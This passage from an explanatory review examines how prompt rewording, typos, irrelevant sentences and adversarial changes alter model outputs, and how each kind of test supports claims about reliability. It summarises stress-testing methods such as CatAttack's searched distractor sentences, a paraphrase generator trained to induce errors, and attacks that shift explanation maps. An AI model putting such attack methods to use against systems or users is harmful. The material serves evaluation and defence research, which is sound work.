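| Gemma 3 4B | 0.32–0.42 | 0.63–1.23 | 2.11–2.31 |
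| Gemma 3 12B | 0.24–0.32 | 0.53–0.92 | 1.61–1.75 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.47–0.53 | 0.58–0.89 | 1.28–1.41 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.28–0.35 | 0.28–0.60 | 0.99–1.03 |

Rewording the prompt usually changed the answer more than chance did, but less than a change of policy did. The mildest rewording, which replaced "request" with "make a request for", changed Qwen3 14B's answers no more than repeating the original prompt did.

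Rewording a statement changed the larger models' answers less, but their answers also varied less between policies. For the "it is the certificate that" rewording, the variance due to wording was about a third of the variance due to policy in both Gemma models. So at least some of the larger model's stability came from giving answers closer to neutral overall.

### Formats, worst prompts and new numbers

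In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the format of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. When the prompts included a few worked examples, these changes shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Formats that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another, so comparing models with a single format may be unfair to some of them.

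*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* looked at rewordings of individual requests rather than of instructions for a whole task. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people corrected them. A GPT-4 model then estimated the probability that a tested model's answer was better than its own.

The 45-point gap for Llama-2-70B-chat comes from choosing the best and worst wording separately for each request. The model's average score was 29.2%, with a standard deviation of 15.6 points across wordings. If scores were normally distributed with that standard deviation, the best and worst of eleven wordings would differ by about 50 points on average, so the gap is about as large as we would expect. The gap and the standard deviation also include any variation that eleven runs of one prompt would have produced.

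The worst wording also differed from model to model. All three Llama 2 models had the same worst wording for only about 2% of requests, and the two Gemma models for about 13%. If each model's worst wording were random, we would expect about 1% and 9%. Knowing which wordings failed on one model therefore does little to help a user avoid bad wordings on another.

In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple changed the names and numbers in grade-school math problems to make a test called GSM-Symbolic. Accuracy varied between sets of problems made from the same templates, and new numbers lowered it more than new names did. But new numbers also change the right answer, so the test measures whether a model can solve other problems of the same form, not whether it keeps its answer when the meaning stays the same. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, scored about 95% on both the original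 and the altered problems.

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these early studies, *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*. They gave five open models 200 examples from each of 120 tasks, with the original instructions and 26 paraphrases of them, for a total of 3.24 million combinations of model, prompt and example. The median gain from a paraphrase was 1.16%, and the median loss was 0.87%.

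Choosing the best paraphrase for each task would have improved Llama 3 8B's performance by 21.1%. That figure overstates what a user could gain, because choosing the best paraphrase requires knowing the scores in advance. Some paraphrases also added useful information. One replaced a request to determine how people feel about a text with a request to say whether the sentiment is positive, negative or neutral, which gave the model the possible answers.

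Of the five models that Wahle and colleagues tested, the largest, Command R+ (104 billion parameters), was the most sensitive to rewording. They nonetheless concluded that smaller models are more sensitive, and Llama 3 8B did have more to gain from rewording than the 70-billion-parameter version.

### Does rigid scoring create the sensitivity?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. One common method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options and counts the most probable one as its answer, without using the text the model writes. Another searches that text for an answer in a fixed format. If a reworded prompt leads the model to write "the second option" instead of "B", either method may mark a correct answer wrong.

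One study tested seven models on six benchmarks and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt's wording when answers were scored by the probabilities the model gave them. Using the judge instead reduced the standard deviation from 28 points to 0.5. It also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different wordings from 0.30 to 0.92.

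The improvement doesn't depend on using a language model as the judge. For a set of math problems, Hua and colleagues used a program that recognizes equivalent expressions, and the rankings agreed almost exactly as much as they did with the judge (0.959 and 0.965). When the judge scored GPT-4.1-mini's answers on ARC-Challenge, accuracy varied by only about 0.5 points across wordings that included different answer formats. That is much smaller than the gaps Sclar and colleagues found in 2023, although the tasks and prompts also differ.

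Hua and colleagues make a strong case that rigid scoring can produce huge differences in overall accuracy. They go further, though, and conclude that wording has minimal impact on whether answers are correct. Their own human check counts against this. For each benchmark, people judged one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 wordings:

| Benchmark | Model | Questions with both right and wrong answers |
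|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 12% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | Gemma 2 | 14% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma 2 | 20% |
| MATH (competition problems) | GPT-4.1-mini | 32% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 34% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Gemma 2 | 48% |
| All six | | 27% |

Rigid scoring can't explain these changes because people scored the answers by reading them, and random sampling should explain little because the models always chose their most probable token. The disagreement is partly about what counts as sensitive. Stable averages can reassure a developer who wants to rank models, but someone who asks a single question may still get a wrong answer because of its wording.

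Other studies that don't rely on rigid scoring also found changes. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* used a GPT-4 judge, and Huang and colleagues limited the model to seven possible replies. Errica and colleagues' results are more open to Hua's objection. They counted any reply outside the allowed classes as an extra class, so a formatting failure could raise the sensitivity score.

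### Why averages can stay stable

Rewording a prompt can leave overall accuracy the same if it helps on some questions and hurts on others. Statisticians call this an interaction between wording and question. In the worked table, all the wordings have the same overall accuracy, so the whole effect of wording is interaction.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured the interaction between prompt wording and example in four models from two families. On average, this interaction accounted for 54% of the variability in results on individual examples, and on some tasks it accounted for more than 70%. Few wordings were consistently the best or worst across examples.

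Sadrieh also found a possible cause in training. When a model trains on several wordings of the same instruction, each wording produces its own gradient, which indicates how to adjust the parameters. For 57% of parameters, the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite signs. Ordinary training averages the gradients, and about a fifth of their size cancelled out because of these conflicts.

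Sadrieh therefore tried combining the gradients by settling each conflict in favor of one direction. When training could adjust all of a model's parameters, this nearly halved the variance on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy. Simply training on more wordings raised accuracy more but didn't reliably reduce that variance. This suggests that developers can reduce prompt sensitivity directly, and that improving accuracy won't necessarily reduce it.

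### Medical questions and newer models

A change of wording matters more when the answer is medical advice. In 2025, Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues altered patients' messages, for example by adding typos, extra spaces, and uncertain or dramatic language, then asked four models what the patients should do. The models became 7% to 9% more likely to recommend that patients manage their condition at home. This consistent shift is more worrying than random changes because it would leave more patients without care. Some of the alterations, such as uncertain language, might carry medical information, but extra spaces don't.

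*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) provides much weaker evidence. Alkaeed replaced medical terms and rephrased questions from an exam, using 100 samples for each kind of change, and reported that accuracy fell from 98–99% to 94–95%. These figures appear to match the share of valid responses, which differs from the share of correct diagnoses. The rewordings are also questionable. One replaced "auscultation", which means listening to the body, with "stethoscope". The models included GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so the results wouldn't describe current systems well even if the measurements were sound.

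Studies of newer models give mixed results. Li and colleagues found that paraphrasing prompts produced no reliable shift in four models' overall choices. They ran the models at their lowest thinking settings, which limit how much a model reasons before it answers.

More reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more stable. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 in its standard and thinking modes, using 100 items per task. The two modes were about equally accurate on clean text, but random keyboard typos lowered the thinking mode's average accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, the largest drop among the leading models in the study. Typos lowered accuracy most on grade-school math problems, where some of them would have changed the right answer unless numbers were excluded from the changes.

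These models are not the strongest available at the end of 2026, so we can't infer from the results how often rewording changes the strongest models' answers. The results are still a reason to test for such changes, even when a model's average score is high.

### A bound on the effect of rewording

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, try to explain mathematically why models react to wording. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces lists of numbers called hidden states. Their argument goes as follows:

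1. Let h₀ be the hidden state for the original prompt and h₁ the one for the reworded prompt. The difference between them is Δh = h₁ − h₀.
2. Let π(y | h) be the probability that the model's next token is y, such as the letter of the right option. If h₁ is close to h₀, a first-order Taylor expansion treats the log probability as a straight-line function of h:

   log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y | h₀)·Δh

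3. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

   |log π(y | h₁) − log π(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇log π(y | h₀)‖·‖Δh‖

The right-hand side is the length of the gradient times the distance between the two representations. For example, if the gradient has length 0.1 and the distance is 2, the log probability can change by at most 0.2, so a 40% probability would stay between about 33% and 49%. If the distance is 20, the log probability can change by up to 2, and the 40% probability could fall to about 5%.

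Liu and Chu measured the gradient and the distance in 11 small models, with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gradient was smaller in later layers, but the distance grew from near zero to about 70, and their product rose. In contrast, an image classifier mostly brought pictures of the same class closer together from layer to layer. They conclude that language models move prompts with the same meaning apart, which makes different answers possible.

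Goodfellow and colleagues used the same kind of expansion in 2014 to explain adversarial examples. Their attack aligns the change with the gradient. People don't do this when they reword a prompt, so although rewordings aren't random, their effect may be far below the limit, like that of random noise in an image.

A low upper bound would guarantee a stable answer, but a high one can't explain why an answer changes, because it allows both stable and unstable answers. The inequality is also only approximate, because it leaves out the nonlinear part of the function, which may be large when two hidden states are 70 apart. Each layer's bound limits the same final difference, so if all the bounds were valid, only the lowest would matter, and a higher bound in later layers couldn't make the output less stable.

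The contrast with the image classifier is also doubtful, because Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's representations to the same length before measuring distances but did not scale the language models' representations. The distance between two unscaled hidden states can grow because the states get longer, even if the angle between them stays the same.

Their choice of output also raises the dispute over scoring again. Some of their prompts tell the model to reply with A, B, C or D, and others just ask for an answer. A model might reasonably begin its reply to the second kind with "The", which lowers the probability of the right letter without making the answer wrong. This may also help explain why they found that the prompt template usually affected the raw score of the next token more than the question did.

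Liu and Chu offer two pieces of evidence beyond the inequality. Within each model family, models with higher average bounds tended to have a larger share of wording pairs in which one wording got a correct answer and the other a wrong one. But each family had only two or three models, and with two models a straight line fits perfectly whatever the results.

They also copied a hidden state from the run on one wording into the run on another. For Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log probability between the two runs was 2.49. It fell to 1.66 when they copied the state a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 at the halfway point, and 0.73 at three-quarters.

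This confirms that the effect of wording passes through these hidden states, but such a drop in the difference is hard to avoid. Copying the complete state would make the rest of the computation identical and reduce the difference to zero, so they presumably copied only part of it, such as the state at the last token. The later the layer at which they copied it, the fewer layers remained in which the rest of the prompt could affect the answer. Huang and colleagues did a similar experiment with their political statements and also found that copying states in the middle to late layers best restored the original answer.

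### Sentences found by search

Rules or people produced most of the rewordings above without consulting the tested model. By contrast, for CatAttack (2025), Meghana Rajeev and colleagues searched for irrelevant sentences that make models fail at math. One language model proposed additions to math problems, and the researchers kept those that made DeepSeek V3 answer incorrectly. They then took a few of these sentences, including one saying that cats sleep for most of their lives, and added them unchanged to new problems for stronger reasoning models. The additions roughly tripled DeepSeek R1's error rate, which had been low.

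The search happened only once, so CatAttack's results on new problems measure how often a fixed sentence causes errors on problems that weren't used to choose it. They aren't worst-case scores in the usual sense. Because the researchers picked sentences that had already caused errors, the results also don't measure how often an ordinary irrelevant sentence causes errors. A fair control would add irrelevant sentences that nobody had selected for their effect.

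Irrelevant sentences can greatly reduce accuracy even when no one has searched for the ones that cause errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses to math problems that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, and accuracy fell by up to 65%. These clauses resembled parts of the problem, so a model could easily treat them as information needed for the answer. CatAttack's result is more surprising, though the effect was smaller, because a remark about cats is much easier to recognize as irrelevant.

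A search can also find paraphrases that cause errors in models other than the one it targeted. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a paraphrase generator trained to make Qwen2.5 3B give wrong answers to factual questions. Its paraphrases also caused errors in GPT-5, and on question sets that the generator hadn't trained on. Stronger models generally made fewer errors on a single paraphrase, but they still failed when scored on the worst of several.

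This is compatible with the finding that different models rarely share the same worst wording. That finding came from comparing a handful of ordinary paraphrases of each request, while a generator can learn what kinds of wording cause errors across thousands of questions. A wording can also cause errors in several models without being the worst one for any of them.

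## What does each kind of test show about reliability?

A single adversarial example can prove that a harmless change sometimes makes a model give a wrong answer, but it can't show how often this happens. Researchers can estimate that rate from a random sample, though a determined search might still find errors that the sample missed. Many arguments about robustness use single examples to support claims about how often models fail, or random samples to support claims that a search would find no errors.

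### Two inferences

Suppose a bank uses a language model to sort customers' messages into urgent and routine. A tester searches for a harmful typo and finds one:

1. The model labels "My card was stolen" as urgent.
2. Changing "stolen" to "stoln" leaves the correct label the same.
3. The model labels "My card was stoln" as routine.
4. Therefore, at least one typo that shouldn't matter changes the model's answer.

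If the premises are true, the conclusion is certain, however the tester found the typo. The second premise is often the weak one, as it was for many synonym attacks. Checking the third may require repeated runs if the model picks its words at random. But the premises don't establish how many typos have this effect, how often customers make them, or how many the tester tried.

A blind test supports a different conclusion:

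1. The tester draws 1,000 of last month's messages at random.
2. The model mislabels 12 of them.
3. Therefore, the model's error rate on last month's messages was probably between 0.6% and 2.1% (a 95% confidence interval).

A forecast for next month requires the further assumption that the messages will be similar. That assumption fails if a fraudster starts sending the bank messages designed to get the wrong label. A low error rate also doesn't guarantee that errors are hard to find, because random changes can almost always miss an error that lies very close to an ordinary input.

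### Three calculations

If a model fails at rate p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 trials, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This upper limit on the rate is roughly 3/n, so showing with the same confidence that a rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

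This calculation requires independent trials, and variants of one item are not independent. Suppose the 300 trials are 30 rewordings of each of 10 messages. If all the rewordings of a message succeed or fail together, the tester has only 10 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to 26%. The true limit is usually between these two, because failures tend to cluster on certain items.

Now suppose each variant of a message independently has a 2% chance of failing. The chance that at least one of 50 variants fails is

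1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

Suppose a model fails on 2% of variants, and the failures are independent. The chance that at least one variant of a message fails is then 64% with 50 variants and 98% with 200. Trying many variants and keeping the worst can therefore make a rare error nearly certain, even without a gradient or a sophisticated search. If instead every variant of 2% of the messages failed and no others did, the worst-of-50 failure rate would be only 2%.

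Rare errors also add up when many people use a model. A model that fails once in a million uses would fail about a thousand times in a billion uses, but a test with 300 trials would have only a 0.03% chance of finding a failure. A thousand failures would matter far more if they were cars braking for no reason than if they were mislabeled holiday photographs.

### Do real attackers need invisible changes?

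Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that most research on defenses had little to do with real security. They divided attackers into five groups according to which inputs they can use, which they called the attacker's action space:

| Action space | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with changes nobody can notice | No compelling example found |
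| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any changes that keep its content | A cropped or re-filmed boxing match that gets past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems real to a person | An advertisement that secretly gives a voice assistant a command |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that contains what the attacker wants to deliver | Spam or malware |
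| Unconstrained input | Anything | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Well over fifty papers used rules closest to the first of these, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a small limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to keep the changed input indistinguishable from the original, and couldn't find a compelling one. Someone who wants to make a self-driving car crash can knock over a stop sign or put a bag over it, so they don't need the subtly altered sign that researchers often gave as an example.

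An attacker may not need to change the input at all. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary inputs and hopes that the model gets one wrong. A defense that lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs makes this attack more likely to succeed.

Whether such a defense is worthwhile depends partly on how common attacks are. If a share q of inputs come from an attacker who stays within the budget, a model's overall accuracy is

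(1 − q) × (accuracy on clean inputs) + q × (accuracy under attack)

Mądry and colleagues' defended CIFAR-10 network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under their 20-step attack. An ordinary network scored 95.2% on clean images and close to zero under attack. The defended network is therefore more accurate overall only if more than about 15% of images are attacks. For the current leading defended network on CIFAR-10, the threshold is about 7% compared with the best ordinary classifiers. Both thresholds weight all errors equally, so they would be lower if successful attacks did more harm than ordinary mistakes.

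Robustness within a budget may also give little protection outside it. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits had withstood many attempts to fool it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When Gilmer and colleagues drew visible lines across the digits at random angles, they needed a median of six tries to cause an error. Another attack changed only the background and succeeded on every digit, although people could still read them.

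In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) judged that the critique "still partially holds up". They found that researchers had since moved toward more realistic attacks, including some that aren't limited to small changes and some that require less knowledge of the model.

### Why worst-case tests are still useful

A search can reveal that a model depends on something it shouldn't, even if no attacker would exploit it. Blind tests often miss this because the misleading cue and the correct label usually occur together. Using the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied even raises a network's score on an ordinary test set.

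Attackers also adapt their inputs to the defense, so a low error rate on past attacks may not last. If an attacker always uses the same procedure, the defender can collect examples and train on them, but an attacker who can see or query the new model can look for whatever it still gets wrong. Gilmer and colleagues accept that attackers adapt, and recommend testing against attackers with realistic goals and abilities instead of against small changes alone.

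Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors' suggestion that a model with errors in a larger part of the input space should be easier to attack. He replied that the size of that region usually doesn't matter, and that it's more important whether attackers can find errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method, for example, produces a single altered image from each original. These images take up no volume in image space, but most undefended models get them wrong.

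Goodfellow's argument is persuasive because nobody draws inputs evenly from all of image space. The paper also describes an artificial task where an attacker could reliably find errors even though the model's test error was below one in 100 million. A tester would need at least 300 million random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing an error.

### Stripes and stereo cameras

A visible pattern can cause errors in real equipment, even without an attacker. In September 2026, the University of Florida announced that repeated patterns such as black and white stripes can make stereo cameras misjudge distances (*Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*). Sara Rampazzi's team found the weakness in several sensors, in conventional algorithms and in AI models.

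A stereo system has two cameras side by side. It finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far the point has shifted from one picture to the other. Nearby points shift more than distant ones. *DepthVanish* (2025), which describes a related attack, explains why repetition causes trouble. If C(x, d) measures how badly pixel x in one picture matches the pixel d places away in the other, the system looks for the d with the lowest C. When a pattern repeats every s pixels,

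C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for any whole number n

so several shifts match about equally well.

If the cameras are 20 cm apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the distance in meters is 200/d, where d is the shift in pixels. A car 10 meters away gives a shift of 20 pixels. If the car has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels in the picture, shifts of 15 and 25 pixels also match well, so the system may place the car at 13.3 or 8 meters.

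Repetition makes such an error possible but not certain. *DepthVanish* reports that a patch with a plainly repeated pattern had little effect, with the system estimating its distance as 7.1 meters instead of 7. But Rampazzi's team found that a small pattern in the right place can be enough to cause the error. In one test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and part of the vehicle appeared close enough to trigger a response such as braking.

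These attack results show that the failure can happen and that repeated matches cause it. The University of Florida announcement doesn't include a failure rate for ordinary driving. Rampazzi points out that the problem can also occur naturally, for instance with a striped fence. A blind test that compares estimated distances with accurate measurements while driving past many fences could show how often the problem occurs and how much it matters on the road.

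The stripes are also plainly visible, so they wouldn't count as an attack within a small pixel budget. A good score on a standard attack benchmark would therefore be weak evidence about this risk. To address the cause, the team added software that helps conventional algorithms recognize repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns.

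### When ordinary use works like a search

Ordinary use resembles a search when someone tries many inputs and keeps one that exploits an error. A person trying to get a banned picture past a filter may crop it, recolor it and upload it again. If the filter has an independent 2% chance of missing each version, 50 attempts give the same 64% chance of success as before. Blocking the account after one failed attempt would cut the chance to 2% without changing the model, if the person can't open new accounts.

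Retrying can make failures more or less likely, depending on which answer the person stops at. Someone who can recognize a correct answer will stop at one, so more attempts help. But someone who wants to hear that it's safe to stop taking a medicine may keep rephrasing the question until they get that answer. If that answer is wrong and each rewording independently has a 5% chance of producing it, ten rewordings have about a 40% chance of producing it at least once.

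Software can make the same kind of selection, as when an automatic prompt tuner tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores come from an imperfect model, the tuner may select a prompt that scores well because of that model's errors. Gilmer and colleagues connect adversarial examples to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful when people optimize for it.

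For example, suppose a program generates solutions to a coding problem until one passes a set of checks. The checks accept every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones. If 20% of the generated solutions are correct, only about 4% of the accepted solutions will be wrong. But if the problem is so hard that only 0.1% are correct, about 91% of the accepted solutions will be wrong, even though the checks are just as accurate.

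A test of a single attempt can't predict how a system will perform when people or programs select among many attempts. Testers also need to imitate the selection, with the same number of attempts and the same stopping rule.

### Does a failure show that a model doesn't understand?

Goodfellow and colleagues inferred from adversarial examples that image classifiers can label most images correctly without understanding the concepts behind the labels. Inferring a lack of understanding from a failure assumes that a system with the relevant understanding would have succeeded under the same conditions.

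Firestone (2020) questions this premise in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Competence is the knowledge behind an ability, and performance is what a person or system does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that seem to float. This suggests that they expect objects to fall and drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands.

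Firestone proposes three ways to compare people and machines more fairly. One is to give machines human limits. A network receives exact pixel values, whereas a person sees a screen through imperfect eyes. Some adversarial changes are too small for an ordinary screen to display, so a person's failure to react to them isn't evidence of how the brain processes images.

Another approach is to give people a machine's limits. A network trained on ImageNet has to choose one of its labels even for a meaningless pattern, while a person can say it isn't anything. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone had people choose from such labels, and they agreed with the networks more often than they would have by chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and fell to near chance after they controlled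 for things like the choice of images and labels. This reply weakens the case that people and networks see these images similarly. It also supports Firestone's broader point, because it shows how much the result depends on the options people have.

The third is to choose materials that suit people and materials that suit networks. People can recognize an object from a small piece of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy drops suddenly. Networks' accuracy fell gradually on the same pieces, which had been chosen by testing people. Some researchers took this as a fundamental difference between people and networks, but when another team chose pieces by testing a network, the network's accuracy dropped suddenly too.

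Some failures remain after these adjustments. In a 2018 study that Firestone discusses, nine convolutional networks were at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. People learned one version of the task from about six examples, but the best network hadn't learned it after a million. The networks had the same two possible answers as people, and poor eyesight couldn't explain why people did better. This is much stronger evidence that those networks lacked an ability than one misclassified photograph, but it doesn't show that newer models lack it.

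The same distinction matters for language models. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* notes that the extra demands of a task can hide a model's abilities. The dispute over rigid scoring showed that having to answer in a fixed format is one such demand.

### People can be influenced too

Adversarial changes made for networks can also affect people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) attacked ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurred images roughly as the eye does. They changed each pixel value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is visible but leaves the object recognizable.

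In one experiment, 38 people saw original and attacked images for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by flashing patterns that interrupted further processing. They then chose between two labels, such as cat and dog, and made more mistakes on the attacked images. To check whether the changes had simply made the images harder to see, the researchers turned each change upside down before adding it to the image. Participants did better on these control images, although the changes were almost as large.

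In another test, neither label was correct. Participants might see an airplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, and then choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attack's target label more often than chance, which is hard to explain by poor image quality alone.

People with unlimited time usually still recognized the original object. But Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that altered images had a small effect on people's choices even without a time limit. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. The alterations changed pixel values by 2 to 16. People chose the version the networks favored roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

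The effect on people is much weaker than the effect of the same kind of change on a network. Participants were choosing between two nearly identical pictures, and a slight preference doesn't mean that they mistook an elephant for a clock. These experiments show that people and networks share some sensitivity, but they don't show that both are equally easy to fool.

They also don't measure how robust people are in the worst case. The researchers could use a network's gradient to search for changes that cause errors, but they couldn't do this with a person's brain, so they had to rely on changes designed for networks working on people too. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that people might be fundamentally more robust, or might have weaknesses that attacks on these networks don't find.

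### Errors that come from the method

A model may also respond to artefacts, which are systematic patterns produced by the interaction between a method and the world, rather than real properties of the object or random noise. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, Buckner (2020) suggests that some adversarial features are artefacts. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes because of the Doppler effect. Someone who doesn't know about the effect will wrongly conclude that the horn itself changed, but someone who does can use the drop in pitch to calculate the train's speed.

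An artefact can help a model make correct predictions and still mislead it elsewhere. If some adversarial features are artefacts, a mistake caused by one doesn't show that the model has learned nothing about the object, or that it has found a real pattern people can't see. To interpret the mistake, researchers have to find out where the feature comes from.

Buckner suggests applying many different methods to the same data, since a feature that appears with all of them is less likely to be an artefact. The striped patterns show a limit of this approach. Different stereo algorithms and AI models had the same weakness because they all had to match points between two pictures. A laser sensor, which measures distance without matching two pictures, would be a better check than another stereo model. Buckner acknowledges that researchers who don't know what causes a feature won't know which aspects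 of their methods to vary.

For someone deciding whether to rely on a system, the cause of a failure matters mainly because it helps predict when the failure will happen again. A car that brakes unnecessarily is dangerous whether its model lacks an ability or has the ability but failed to use it.

### Which test each claim needs

| Claim about a model | Test it needs |
|---|---|
| A harmless typo can change its answer | One example in which the correct answer stays the same, with repeated runs if the model's output is random |
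| It fails on about 1% of customers' messages | A random sample of real messages, with people checking the answers |
| It fails less than once in a million uses | About 3 million independent, realistic trials without a failure |
| Rewording changes its answers more than chance does | Many rewordings that preserve meaning, compared with repeated runs of the original prompt |
| No change within a stated budget can alter its answer to this input | A mathematical proof that covers every allowed change |
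| Real attackers will find it hard to fool | Attacks that adapt to the defense and use any input a real attacker could submit; failed attacks are evidence but not proof |
| It stays reliable when users retry or software tunes prompts | A test with the same number of attempts and the same rule for choosing among them |
| It depends on a particular misleading cue | A comparison that changes the cue and keeps everything else the same |
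| It lacks an ability that people have | Repeated failures on tasks that give people and the model comparable information, answer choices and practice |

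## Does an unstable explanation have to be an unfaithful one?

An unstable explanation can be faithful, since a feature attribution can change completely after a tiny change to the input and be right both times. A stable attribution can also have nothing to do with how the model works. Many researchers still judge faithfulness by stability, partly because they can measure stability without knowing how the model produced its output.

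### How attribution methods score an input

Gradient saliency rates each input value by how fast the model's score for its chosen class changes as that value increases. These ratings describe the slope at a single point, so they can change abruptly. Suppose a small change to an image moves the input of a ReLU unit from 0.01 to −0.01. The unit's output hardly changes, but its contribution to the gradient disappears.

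Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the input x. With s steps, the attribution for input value j is approximately

(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · (1/s) · Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (x − x′)·k/s)/∂xⱼ

where f is the class score and k runs from 1 to s. The attributions add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′). They can change if the path crosses a different part of the network's function, or if someone picks another baseline.

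LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses only the model's outputs. To explain an answer about a sentence, it deletes random sets of words and runs the model on several hundred of the resulting variants. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the output from which words are present, with variants closer to the original counting more in the fit. The explanation is the weight the formula gives each word. Each run draws new variants, so a word's weight can change in size or sign between runs on the same sentence, as Ilaria Vascotto and colleagues point out in a chapter of *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (edited by Guidotti, Schmid and Longo, 2025).

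SHAP, another common method, averages how much the output changes when a word or value joins each possible subset of the others.

All these methods depend on choices about what to compare the input with. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between methods to these choices. Attribution methods often disagree even when the input is unchanged. The paper cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that two explanations put the inputs in the same order and about 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

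### Attacks on explanations

In 2017, Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues showed that small changes to a photograph could greatly alter its attribution map without changing the classifier's predicted label. Two years later, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues made the map match a target they chose, again without changing the prediction.

Dombrowski and colleagues attributed the instability to curvature. All the nearby images with the same class score form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is at right angles to it. Moving along the surface keeps the score the same, but if the surface bends sharply, even a short move turns the gradient a lot. Suppose the contour is a circle of radius r. Moving a distance s along it turns the gradient by s/r radians. A move of 0.0157 turns it by 90 degrees if the radius is 0.01, but by less than a tenth of a degree if the radius is 10.

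They therefore suggested computing explanations from a smoothed copy of the network, with the sharp corner of each ReLU rounded off. The resulting map is more stable, but it describes the smoothed copy, whose gradients may differ from those of the network that made the prediction.

For text, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) described a search much like TextFooler in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*. Unlike TextFooler, it rejects any synonym that changes the predicted label and keeps the one that changes the attribution most. They tested it on short film reviews with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. With less than 10% of the words changed, the rank correlation between the old and new integrated gradients averaged 0.65.

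Choosing at random among the permitted replacements gave a correlation of 0.80. More than half of the drop from a perfect 1 therefore occurred without selecting replacements for their effect on the explanation.

The search kept DistilBERT's label the same, but the model's average confidence fell from 97% to 82% after four replacements. In one case, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick", and confidence that the review was negative fell from 98% to 57%. The model probably weighed the words differently in the two versions. RoBERTa gives cleaner evidence, because its average confidence stayed at 98% and its correlations were still only 0.64 with the search and 0.81 without it.

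Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, used a language model to find replacement words that fit the context. Changing "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key" lowered a classifier's confidence only from 99% to 95%, but the correlation between the attributions before and after the change was −0.05. With so few words, though, a change in one or two scores can eliminate a correlation.

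*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, May 2026) describes X-Shift, an attack on a common kind of CLIP explanation that divides an image into patches and scores how well each patch matches a caption. X-Shift searches for a change to the image that makes the patches match an irrelevant caption, such as "ground", while CLIP still labels the picture "bench". The overlap between the top patches before and after the attack, measured as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either, ranged from 0.45 to 0.87 across three datasets and three versions of CLIP. An overlap of 0.45 means that about 62% of the top patches stayed the same.

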